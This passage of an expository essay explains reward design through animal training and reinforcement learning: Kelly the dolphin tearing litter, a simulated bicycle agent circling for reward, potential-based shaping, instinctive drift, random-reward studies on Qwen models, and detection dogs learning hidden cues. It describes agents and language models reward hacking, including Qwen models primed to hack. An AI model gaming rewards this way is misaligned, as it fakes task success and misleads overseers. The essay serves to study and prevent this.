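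Counting works only if situations recur exactly, and camera images almost never do. Many programs therefore reward the agent for reaching situations whose outcome it predicts badly, on the assumption that it hasn't seen much of them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) showed how this can go wrong by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. The agent couldn't predict the next channel, so it earned a bonus for each change and learned to find the goal much more slowly.

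For language models, the problem is usually too little variety. Reinforcement training makes successful answers more likely, and a model can end up giving only a few kinds of answer. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a separate model to judge whether two answers differed in substance or only in wording. They then multiplied each answer's quality score by a score for how different it was from the others in its group, so an answer with a quality score of zero got no reward, however unusual it was. Models trained this way gave better and more varied answers than models trained on quality alone. In competition mathematics, they were more likely to be right both on the first attempt and at least once in several attempts.

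Pryor's trainers rewarded any new movement with fish, without scoring its quality. This suited them because they wanted to see what the dolphins would do. Someone training an agent usually wants new solutions to a particular problem, so the novelty reward needs a check that the solutions work. It also needs a judge that can tell new solutions from old ones. Li and colleagues' judge can score a reworded answer as new, much as Hou's observers eventually could no longer tell one leap from another.

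## Rewards earned without doing the job: torn litter and a circling bicycle

The budgerigar that earned food by pecking a wall had found a flaw in a computer's reward rule. Human trainers leave such flaws too. In the best-known story, trainers in Mississippi rewarded their dolphins with fish for bringing litter, and a dolphin named Kelly learned to tear up paper and hand it in one piece at a time.

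### Kelly and the rock

The boating magazine Soundings gives the usual version of the story. All the dolphins at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies learned to keep any litter that fell into their pools until they saw a trainer, then trade it for fish. When people dropped paper, a dolphin named Kelly wedged it beneath a rock on the pool floor. Once a trainer came by, she tore off a piece, traded it for a fish, and went back for another piece.

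The magazine took this from a 2003 article in the British newspaper the *Guardian*, which is also the source of the story's second half. In that half, Kelly handed in a gull, was well rewarded for it, and began saving fish to use as bait for more gulls.

A better source for part of the story is Tim Hoffland, a trainer Eveleth interviewed for *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* (2018). Hoffland became director of training at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport in 1991 and worked with Kelly for about 15 years. In this account, a dolphin got the same amount of fish for any piece of litter, large or small. Kelly hid litter when no trainers were around and brought small pieces later. The trainers noticed that she often swam straight to the bottom while the other dolphins searched the pool. They learned why only when they drained the pool to replace some glass and found a pile of rubbish under the rocks.

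Hoffland was there, but he gave his account more than ten years after Kelly had left, and Eveleth's article has nothing about tearing or gulls. The small pieces may already have been small when they fell into the pool. If so, Kelly was only saving up litter, and the trainers still got a cleaner pool, but later.

The two versions name different places, but *Is Enrichment Always Enriching and How Would You Know?* (Lyn, Bahe and colleagues, 2020) lists both Hoffland and Marine Life's former president among the institute's staff. The paper also shows that the institute can document behaviour carefully. Its observers practised until they agreed at least 85 per cent of the time, then recorded two dolphins' behaviour in fifteen one-minute intervals, twice on most days. There seems to be no such record of Kelly's litter, nor any account published by the institute. Any notes Marine Life kept may have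 been lost when Hurricane Katrina destroyed the place in 2005.

The dolphin researcher Stan Kuczaj knew of Kelly and wrote about her rescue after the hurricane. Oddly, Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010) never mention her in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, although they were looking for examples of apparent planning and describe captive killer whales that lured gulls with bits of fish and used the birds as toys. That account makes the story of Kelly and the gulls easier to believe, but it also makes it possible that someone attached a killer whale story to a famous dolphin. The evidence for the hoard is therefore one eyewitness account, and the evidence for the tearing and the gulls is a newspaper article and its retellings.

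Ordinary reinforcement would be enough to explain the story, though people usually tell it as proof of cunning. Wet paper tears easily, and if a scrap came away in Kelly's mouth and earned a whole fish, with the rest of the sheet still there to fetch, she would have learned to tear paper without any plan to cheat. Ted Turner, who ran the facility in the Bahamas where Kelly later lived, explained everything she did this way when Eveleth asked about her personality.

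Kuczaj and colleagues think dolphins can plan, but they point out that luck or trial and error can produce behaviour that looks planned. To tell the difference, researchers need the full history of an animal's attempts. They had that history for two dolphins in Florida that had watched divers drop four weights into a box, one at a time, to release a fish. When the researchers put the weights far enough away, both dolphins soon began carrying several at once, which they had never seen anyone do. So dolphins can find easier ways to earn a fish. This shortcut also did the job, because the box needed four weights whether the dolphins brought them separately or together.

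### The bicycle

A similar failure in a machine is much better documented. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. To guide the agent, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

An invented example shows why the agent gained by circling. If each metre of progress towards the goal earns one point and moving away loses none, a bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns about 40 points a lap. It gets about 40 metres closer to the goal during half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points for progress. Circling earns the same in 25 laps, and the agent can keep circling to earn more. Unless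 reaching the goal earns a very large reward, or later rewards count for much less, circling is the better policy.

If the story is true, Kelly's trainers made the same mistake as Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded each piece of litter and ignored the tearing that made more pieces. In the bicycle experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm ignored movement away from the goal, so the agent could retreat and then be rewarded for approaching again.

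### Paying for the difference

Ng and colleagues showed that well-known bugs of this sort come from extra rewards that lack a particular form. To use that form, an engineer first gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the agent is to finishing. A state is the agent's whole situation, such as the bicycle's position, speed and tilt. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

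$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the number that makes later rewards count for less. Riding towards the goal raises the potential and earns points. Riding back again loses them.

A small example often used to teach the idea has four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Every move loses 1 point, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 100. If the agent gets 3 extra points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point from every round trip without ever reaching the goal. If the extra points instead come from giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with $\gamma = 1$, a step forward still earns 2 points but a step back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the extra points.

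The same cancellation happens on any route. Suppose an attempt passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. With each reward discounted according to when it arrives, the extra rewards add up to

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots \\
&\quad + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contains $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The second bracket's $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancels against the third bracket in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it folds up until only the two ends remain:

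$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the other term is zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, and the difference in total reward between any two policies stays the same. The best policies therefore stay the best, and a policy that is nearly as good as the best under the new rewards is also nearly as good as the best at the original task.

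In a task that never ends, the other term goes to zero if $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the potentials stay bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the term is zero if the engineer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually reaches the end.

They also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may spoil the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, so the mathematics was not entirely new.

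### Paying Kelly by weight

To apply this to the pool, let the potential be minus the mass of litter in it, with $\gamma = 1$. If the mass changes from $m$ to $m'$, the payment is

$$F = -m' - (-m) = m - m',$$

which is the amount by which the litter has fallen. Suppose a sheet of paper weighs 20 grams and the trainers pay one fish for every 20 grams.

| What Kelly does | Fish, paid per piece | Fish, paid by the fall in litter |
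|---|---|---|
| Hands in a whole sheet | 1 | 1 |
| Tears a sheet into ten and hands in every piece | 10 | 1, in tenths |
| Hides a sheet under a rock | 0 | 0 |
| Brings in a new sheet and hands it over | 1 | −1, then +1 |

If each piece of litter earns one fish, a sheet torn into $n$ pieces earns $n$ fish. Making the reward proportional to mass removes the gain from tearing, because the pieces have the same total mass as the whole sheet.

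The gulls are harder to deal with than the paper. A trainer can stop the tearing by rewarding Kelly for litter by weight. But a gull is new litter, so it earns her nothing overall only if the trainer penalizes her when it lands in the pool. The trainer can't take back fish she has already eaten. The trainer could withhold later fish until they made up the penalty, but Kelly would then be handing in litter for no reward, and the behaviour might go into extinction. Without a penalty, the trainer rewards Kelly for removing litter and ignores the litter she adds, much as Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle's progress toward the goal and ignored its movement away.

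Another reason potentials don't suit animals, according to Tong and colleagues, is that an animal often has to interrupt what it is doing to collect its reward. The bicycle program can receive a fraction of a point many times a second without slowing down, but a dolphin rewarded with a tenth of a fish at a time would have to keep stopping to eat.

The trainer also has to know how much litter is in the pool. Someone judging from the deck would count hidden litter as removed, so Kelly could earn a fish by pushing a sheet under her rock. Marine Life's trainers didn't find her hoard until they drained the pool. Weighing what she hands over avoids that problem, but then she can earn extra fish from new litter again.

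Kelly's fish also differ from the extra rewards in the theorem because her total depends on how much litter is left at the end, since the trainer wants a clean pool and is rewarding her for it. In the theorem, the final potential must be zero, so the last reward would cover all the litter still in the water, and an idle dolphin would earn as many extra fish as a busy one. The extra rewards only let the dolphin get fish earlier, so the reason to clean the pool would have to come from the task's own reward, such as a bucket of fish at closing time if the pool is clean.

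### A safe potential can still be useless

The theorem covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. A potential that rises towards a dead end can keep an agent early in training there for a long time, even though leaving is still the best policy. A small potential may also have no noticeable effect beside large task rewards.

The ideal potential for a state would be the highest total reward the agent could still expect from there. The agent would then lose points only for mistakes, and lose them at once, so it would need to look only one step ahead. But anyone who knew all those totals would already have solved the task.

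Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid where its moves went the intended way about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the number of moves left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to the negative of that number. In another, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. The agent could earn that amount only once per flag, however long it stayed nearby.

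A potential also can't repair a task reward that is itself wrong. If Kelly's trainers had kept giving her a fish per piece and added a reward based on weight, tearing would still have been her best policy. The added reward would have been the same for a torn sheet as for a whole one, so she would still have earned ten fish for ten pieces instead of one for the whole sheet. To fix this, the trainers would have had to stop rewarding her per piece.

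A small error in the task reward can do a lot of damage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where it earns no reward. Occasionally it gets the chance to move to a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there to a goal state that gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary state.

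Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and the wait in the ordinary state lasts 100 steps on average. A full round then takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 1 point per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The agent can now earn 5 points per step by staying in that state, but still only about 1 per step by completing rounds, so it stays and never reaches the goal. Under the correct rewards, it would lose a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

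The same 5 points would have done no harm as a potential, because the agent would have gained them on entering the preparatory state, earned nothing extra by staying, and lost them on leaving. A good estimate of how promising each state is works very well as a potential, even though it can be disastrous when used directly as a reward.

Marklund and colleagues also show how such a mistake can get into a reward without anyone writing it there. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program works out a reward that would explain their choices. People may well prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. The program is designed as if they were judging only what happened in the clip itself, so it treats promise as reward. In the simplest case, where each pair shows two different single moves from the same state, the learned reward equals the promise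 of each state, give or take a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and promise, but in Marklund and colleagues' example even a slight mixture ruins the policy.

### Potentials from language models

Someone still has to supply the potential. Engineers have built potentials from lists of subgoals, logical formulas and recorded demonstrations, and some now ask a language model to judge how promising a state is. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes this last approach and contrasts it with two earlier systems, Text2Reward and Eureka. In those systems, a language model specifies frequent rewards directly, and mistakes in them can change which policy is best. When a model supplies only the potential, a bad judgement may waste training time, but it doesn't change the best policy.

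The model also needs information about the agent's state. A 2025 attempt relied on a hand-made translation of the agent's surroundings and actions into text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead uses a model that can interpret images, which takes much less human work. Either kind of model may score the same state differently on two occasions, so the program should store each score and use that stored value both when adding and when subtracting. Otherwise the scores won't cancel.

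The theorem also applies when the agent is a language model, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of one. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping function to a reward based on people's preferences, and gives Ng and colleagues' condition for leaving the best policy unchanged. Many people use the term "reward shaping" more loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as any change or addition that turns a sparse reward into frequent feedback, and most such additions aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

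For a mathematics problem, the potential might be an estimate of how likely the unfinished answer is to end up correct. Useless steps would then earn nothing overall, whereas they can earn reward when a program grades each step separately and adds up the grades.

However, this would not help basic GRPO. All the answers in a group start from the same text, so if the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every total and cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The extra rewards can speed up learning only if the training method gives credit to individual steps.

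If a developer left the final potential in to make the totals differ, the model would earn more for a finished answer that the judge rates highly, even if the answer is wrong. This would create an opportunity for reward hacking.

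## Raccoons that kept the coins: natural tendencies against the reward

The circling bicycle earned more reward by not doing the intended task, and so did Kelly the dolphin, if the story about her is true. By contrast, some of the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained for commercial displays learned what earned food, did it well for a while, and then slipped into doing something else that earned them less.

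### Coins, capsules and a dancing chicken

The Brelands worked in Hot Springs, Arkansas, and their animals appeared in zoos, department stores and television commercials. Over 14 years they trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They began as confident followers of Skinner's methods, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes repeated failures that those methods had not led them to expect.

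For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent minutes at a time rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

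Their pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. The pigs started out eager and quick. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coin on the way, rooting it along with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them much hungrier only strengthened the rooting.

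| Animal | What earned food | What it did instead, or as well | Natural behaviour, according to the Brelands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | Putting coins in a box | Rubbed and dipped them | "Washing" food, which may strip the shell from a crayfish |
| Pig | Carrying coins to a bank | Dropped, rooted and tossed them | Rooting for food |
| Chicken | Pecking a plastic capsule off a slide | Dragged it into the cage and pounded it on the floor | Opening seed pods or killing insects |
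| Chicken | Standing on a platform for 15 seconds | Scratched the platform about twice a second | Scratching the ground before eating |

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". If an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour similar to the one it is learning, it drifts towards the instinct with continued practice, even when that delays or prevents the food reward.

This is not reward hacking, because it leaves the animal worse off. The Brelands' rule also had no loophole to close, since coins in the bank earned food and rooting earned none. The scratching chicken is a weaker case because it had to stay on the platform for 15 seconds anyway, so it spent some effort on scratching but lost no food.

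The paper gives examples chosen "more or less at random", with no comparison groups and few counts. One of its few figures is that about a fifth of the chickens failed at the capsule task. Marian Breland Bailey later recalled, in an interview in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that biologists and anthropologists liked the paper. Many behaviour analysts, and at first Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

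### Rats that hunt ball bearings

Later experiments produced similar behaviour under better control. In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes and colleagues (1978) had rats carry ball bearings to a cup in exchange for food or water. The rats took longer to deliver a ball for food than for water, and longer with nylon balls than with metal ones. A rat might hold on to any token that has become valuable, but the difference between materials needs another explanation, perhaps that nylon is nicer to chew.

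The rats in that experiment had to handle the ball to get any food. In another, by Timberlake, Wahl and King in 1982, the ball rolled past before food arrived. *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* (Timberlake and Washburne, 1989) reports that rats in such experiments chase the ball, seize it, bite it and turn it in their paws, much as rats treat insects, although these rats had never hunted. Rats that had been poisoned became reluctant to eat but still attacked the ball.

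Pigeons provide the clearest cases of animals acting against their own interest. They peck a small light that regularly comes on before food. *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001) describes experiments in which each peck delayed or cancelled the food. The pigeons kept pecking, with only a brief interruption.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) suggest that food activates a whole set of behaviours for finding, catching, handling and eating it. Which one appears depends on how soon the food is due and what the signal is like. They found it too simple to say that the signal becomes a substitute for the reward, so that the animal treats the ball as if it were food. They gave pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Pigeons eat grain by pecking, so if substitution were the full explanation, they should have pecked as feeding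 time approached. Instead, they mostly stepped and bobbed their heads along the wall that held the feeder, and rewarding or punishing these movements changed them little.

This account fits the Brelands' capsule results better than simple substitution does. Chickens that had correctly pecked stationary capsules began to grab them once the capsules rolled down the slide. The chickens already associated the capsules with food, so only the movement was new.

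A species' natural diet also makes a difference. Timberlake and Washburne ran the ball experiment on seven other rodent species, all reared in the laboratory. At first the ball rolled by without food. Then a pellet followed every ball, and later the animal got a pellet only if it touched the ball. The table gives the percentage of trials on which the animals touched the ball, averaged across species.

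| Stage | Four species that eat more animal prey | Three species that eat mostly plants |
|---|---|---|
| Ball without food | 11 | 5 |
| Food after every ball | 9 | 3 |
| Food only after touching the ball | 48 | 4 |
| Ball without food again | 42 | 2 |

When food followed every ball, six of the seven species sensibly learned to wait at the food tray, so rats' habit of attacking the ball is not universal even among rodents. The plant-eaters' failure at the third stage is more surprising, because touching the ball was then the only way to get food. Timberlake and Washburne next shaped two gerbils, rewarding them for turning towards the ball, then approaching it, then touching it, and the gerbils came to touch it on 30 to 40 per cent of trials. Shaping had no noticeable effect on the other species they tried. The study used only four animals of each species, and the cotton rats barely moved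 once a ball had appeared, so fear may explain the cotton rats' results better than diet.

### Why hunger makes it worse

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) brought this conflict into reinforcement learning. In their model, responses that a signal draws out automatically compete with the actions that earn the most. A simplified version gives each action $a$ the score

$$q(a) + \omega\, v\, b(a),$$

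where $q(a)$ is the food the action leads to, $v$ is the food the situation promises, $b(a)$ is 1 for the species' natural ways of handling food and 0 for everything else, and $\omega$ is the strength of the natural tendency.

Suppose a coin is worth 1 point of food if the raccoon deposits it now, and 0.98 if the raccoon rubs it for a second first. With $\omega = 0.05$, depositing scores 1 and rubbing scores 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03. A weak tendency is enough to favour rubbing because each second of it loses only 0.02 points of food, although the seconds add up to minutes. If hunger doubles both the value of food and the bonus for rubbing, the scores become 2 and 2.06. The gap in favour of rubbing doubles too, which would explain why the Brelands' hungrier pigs rooted more.

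The model can also explain why the misbehavior starts late, because $v$ is high only after the animal has learned that food follows the coin. It is less convincing for the pigs, which must have learned this long before their performance stopped getting worse.

### Fitting the task to the animal

The Brelands dealt with some of these problems by changing the task. They wanted a chicken to stand still on a platform, but more than half of their chickens scratched instead, so they added a four-note tune and exhibited a "dancing chicken". In another act, a caged chicken pulled a loop to swing a bat at a miniature baseball. This worked well until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. Trained chickens then chased the ball all over the field, so the Brelands put the cage back.

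Skinner did something similar. His rat Pliny had to drop a marble down a hole but kept mouthing it and pulling it back as it disappeared, so according to Timberlake, Skinner built a chimney round the hole. Timberlake calls such adjustments "tuning" and thinks that most laboratory equipment has been heavily tuned. When he tried to build levers for rats from scratch, the rats chewed, shook and tugged at them and nosed underneath. In his experience, misbehaviour of the Brelands' kind is "more the rule than the exception" with a new task or species. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* likewise says that standard levers and food troughs have their present form because it produces reliable behaviour.

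If Timberlake is right, laboratory results make shaping look more general than it is, because researchers had often found a task that suited the animal before they started to measure how well it learned. A trainer therefore has reason to try out the token as well as the steps. The results of Boakes and colleagues suggest choosing a metal token over a nylon one, or rewarding the animal with water if it can't stop chewing.

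### What a language model brings with it

A language model also starts reinforcement training with strong tendencies from pretraining, its earlier learning from text. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) demonstrated how much pretraining matters with experiments that rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random, whether its answers were right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with rewards for correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards.

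Under GRPO, random rewards give right and wrong answers the same average advantage, zero, so seemingly they should teach a model nothing. Qwen models did improve, but their gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

*Spurious Rewards* attributed the gains to clipping, a limit on how far an update can change the probability of each word or part of a word. A typical limit is 20 per cent of the old probability in either direction. If the model chooses a word 90 per cent of the time, the upper limit is 108 per cent, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit of 72 per cent has any effect. Random updates can therefore make likely words likelier on balance. One of Qwen's habits was reasoning in the style of computer code, and strengthening it may have helped the model with mathematics.

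The main reply was that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of them, while a Llama model of similar size could do so for only 3.8 per cent. On problems that weren't in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 overstates Qwen's ability, but memorisation alone doesn't explain why random rewards would make the model produce memorised answers more often, so clipping could still have contributed.

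A third explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. It also rejects contamination as the explanation for its results, because its training problems do not come from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses contamination in the training problems, but a model could still have memorised the test.

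### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already has, and random rewards have become part of the evidence. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever Qwen gained from it must have come from the model, the prompts or the training procedure. This supports the view that those gains drew on existing abilities, but correct rewards may work differently.

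The two sides can also disagree about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 500, with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Training that raises a model's success rate to 50 per cent is very useful, but it has arguably only made an existing behaviour more frequent. *The Invisible Leash* supports this view with a small model that forgot how to solve more problems than it learned to solve. GRPO needs at least one success on a problem to learn from it, but this doesn't rule out new abilities. Skinner taught a pigeon to bowl, which no untrained pigeon does, by building on things it could already do. A model might similarly master easier problems first and then start to solve ones that were previously beyond it.

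The dispute was still open in October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies of random rewards are hard to reconcile because they differ in their prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test how far a model can improve without any information about which answers are correct. Two starting models changed by different amounts even when they trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. Training on strings of random text also had sharply different results depending on whether a prompt to solve a mathematics problem came before the text. The paper's explanation is that the prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

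A sensible precaution for developers is to compare any new reward with a random one, on more than one model family and on problems written after the models were trained. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Models from different families respond differently to the same rewards, as the rodents did to the same ball. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. None of this is instinctive drift, because Qwen's habits raised its score, while the raccoon's grew stronger with practice even though they lost it food.

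Ordinary reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect such drift, because training makes an action less likely if it earns less than the alternatives. The innate bias of Tong and colleagues' simulated students was fixed, and so is the closest equivalent in language models, a penalty for departing from the starting model. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi$ chooses an answer $a$ with a probability proportional to

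$$\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(a)$ is the reward. Suppose the starting model gives a habitual wrong answer 99 per cent of the time and the right answer 1 per cent, and only the right answer earns a reward, of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still gives the right answer less than 3 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. A strong penalty can thus preserve a bad habit, but a developer can turn it down.

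Developers can also change the pretraining itself. The Brelands could choose a different animal or a different coin, but they could not remove a pig's evolved tendency to root. Developers can add or remove text, train the model further on worked solutions, or start again from another model, and then repeat the same reinforcement training to see whether the habit is gone. However, pretraining is expensive, and it may not be obvious which text produced a habit.

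## Detection dogs and rats: hidden cues and finds that cannot be confirmed

A security agency sent two certified explosives dogs to sniff a suspicious bag left in an open field. Neither dog reacted. The bag held 13 kilograms of explosive, apparently a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, which both dogs had learned to find.

People use detection animals because they can't smell the target themselves, so they often can't tell whether the animal is right, or whether it has learned what they meant to teach. Anyone watching the Brelands' pigs could see that they were rooting coins instead of banking them, but a dog that walks past a bag looks the same whether the bag is empty or holds something the dog doesn't recognise.

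### Thirty grams and thirteen kilograms

The agency tested all seven of its dogs in a single day. It normally trained them with 30 grams of explosive, because safety rules rarely allowed more, but the bag held 433 times as much. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, considered three explanations for the dogs' failure: the unusual setting, the recipe of this particular explosive, and the quantity.

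| Test | What the dogs had to find | Dogs that alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bags in a field | 13 kg of the confiscated explosive | 2 of 7 |
| Separate bags in a field | 30 g of the usual training sample | 7 of 7 |
| Row of five boxes, two trials | 30 g of the confiscated explosive | 6 of 7 at least once |
| Row of five boxes, two trials | 30 g of the usual training sample | 7 of 7 both times |
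| Row of three bags, after training on 30 g of the confiscated explosive | 13 kg of the confiscated explosive | 3, then 5, then 6 of 7 |

Every dog found the training sample in the same field, so the setting wasn't the problem. The two dogs that alerted to the 13 kilograms also alerted to one or both of the bags stuffed with newspaper, so they may have been guessing. Across the two box trials, the dogs alerted to the training sample 14 times out of 14 and to the confiscated explosive 10 times out of 14. The recipe may have made a small difference, but chance could also explain the gap.

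Before the last test, trainers rewarded the dogs for finding 30 grams of the confiscated explosive until each had been right three times in a row. Three dogs then picked out the 13-kilogram bag on the first attempt, which is no better than chance with three bags to choose from. The trainers rewarded correct alerts. If a dog did not respond, they led it back to the right bag. By the third trial, six dogs were finding it.

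The quantity of explosive is therefore the best explanation. It also fits a laboratory study cited by Aviles-Rosa and colleagues, in which dogs recognised a familiar smell without further training only if its concentration changed by a factor of about ten or less. People can also mistake a chemical for a different one when it is a hundred times stronger. Most of the agency's dogs had learned to find the smell of 30 grams of explosive rather than explosive in general, as the agency had wanted.

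But there were only seven dogs, with one to four trials each per test, and nobody measured how much vapour came out of the bags. Some dogs may also have improved in the last test because they had learned the smell of the 13-kilogram bag, not of large quantities in general. The dogs met that same bag three times and earned a reward for it.

Some kinds of variety in training seem to help more than others. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite studies in which training with more versions of ammonium nitrate didn't help dogs recognise new versions, and others in which training with mixtures helped them recognise new mixtures. Training with large quantities would probably help too, but it is risky with explosives.

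### Cues the trainer never meant to teach

An animal can also learn to find something that merely accompanies the target. *Working Dogs*, an editorial introducing a collection of research papers, describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers found that it mattered whether someone had put a test strip into the urine samples. The strips had helped the dogs during early training.

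Gloves, tape and containers can become cues if they touch only the targets. Trainers therefore also put these items in the search area without a target, so that the dog learns that responding to them earns no reward.

*In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk, 2013) describes how British trainers in the Second World War deliberately used meat as a cue when teaching dogs to find mines, then removed it in stages. They first put meat on top of deactivated mines, then buried the mines up to the top with the meat still showing. Next they rubbed the mines with meat and buried them completely. In the last stage, they buried mines that had never touched meat. A dog that did well at the third stage might have been detecting only the meat.

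An animal can learn an unintended cue early in training and still respond to it months later. In *Scent detection of Brucella abortus by African giant pouched rats (Cricetomys ansorgei)*, Mwampashi, Cutright and colleagues (2023) trained nine rats in Tanzania to recognise the bacterium that causes brucellosis, a disease of livestock and people. In the first phase, every sample contained the bacterium and earned food, and half of the samples were in blood agar, a jelly used for growing bacteria. Months later, the rats were given blood agar without the bacterium. They wrongly indicated 31 per cent of these samples in the first session and about half in the second, but fewer than 1 per cent of the other negative samples. The researchers suspect that the rats remembered being fed for blood agar. Novelty might have contributed, although it should have worn off by the second session.

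They also checked whether the rats were relying on cues from how the samples had been prepared. A researcher who didn't know the usual routine prepared a full set. The rats found 92.5 per cent of the targets, much as before, and their false alarms rose slightly, to nearly four in 90 negative samples. The rats therefore can't have been relying much on cues from preparation.

### What the handler expects

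The best-known hidden cue is the handler. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 dogs and their handlers carry out eight short searches each. They told the handlers that in some searches, pieces of paper marked the location of drugs or explosives. None of the searches contained drugs or explosives, so all 225 alerts that handlers reported were false. Where there was paper, handlers reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location of alerts more than hidden food or toys did.

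In most US states, an alert by a certified drug dog gives police the right to search a car, and defence lawyers often cite the study. According to a report by the US broadcaster NPR, republished by the radio station WSIU, trainers and handlers denounced the study and many felt tricked. NPR also reported that Lit, who called the study "a real career-ender", could not get their cooperation for further research.

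DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, raise more useful objections. Handlers at work usually don't know whether there is anything to find, but Lit and colleagues told theirs that there was. Lit and colleagues also counted the alerts that handlers called, without separately analysing what the dogs did. The handlers may have cued their dogs to alert, or they may have seen alerts that never happened. Either error can lead to a driver's car being searched, but a trainer needs to know which occurred, because the dog has learned the wrong thing in the first case and the handler has in the second.

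DeChant and colleagues asked 20 professional and 39 amateur teams to search three areas, the third of which was empty. They told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the rest nothing about the number. Amateur teams that hadn't been told searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than those that had, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. But being told didn't reduce false alerts. In the empty area, 40 per cent of the professionals and 51 per cent of the amateurs called at least one alert. Of the eight amateurs who had been told there were only two targets and had found both, two still called an alert there.

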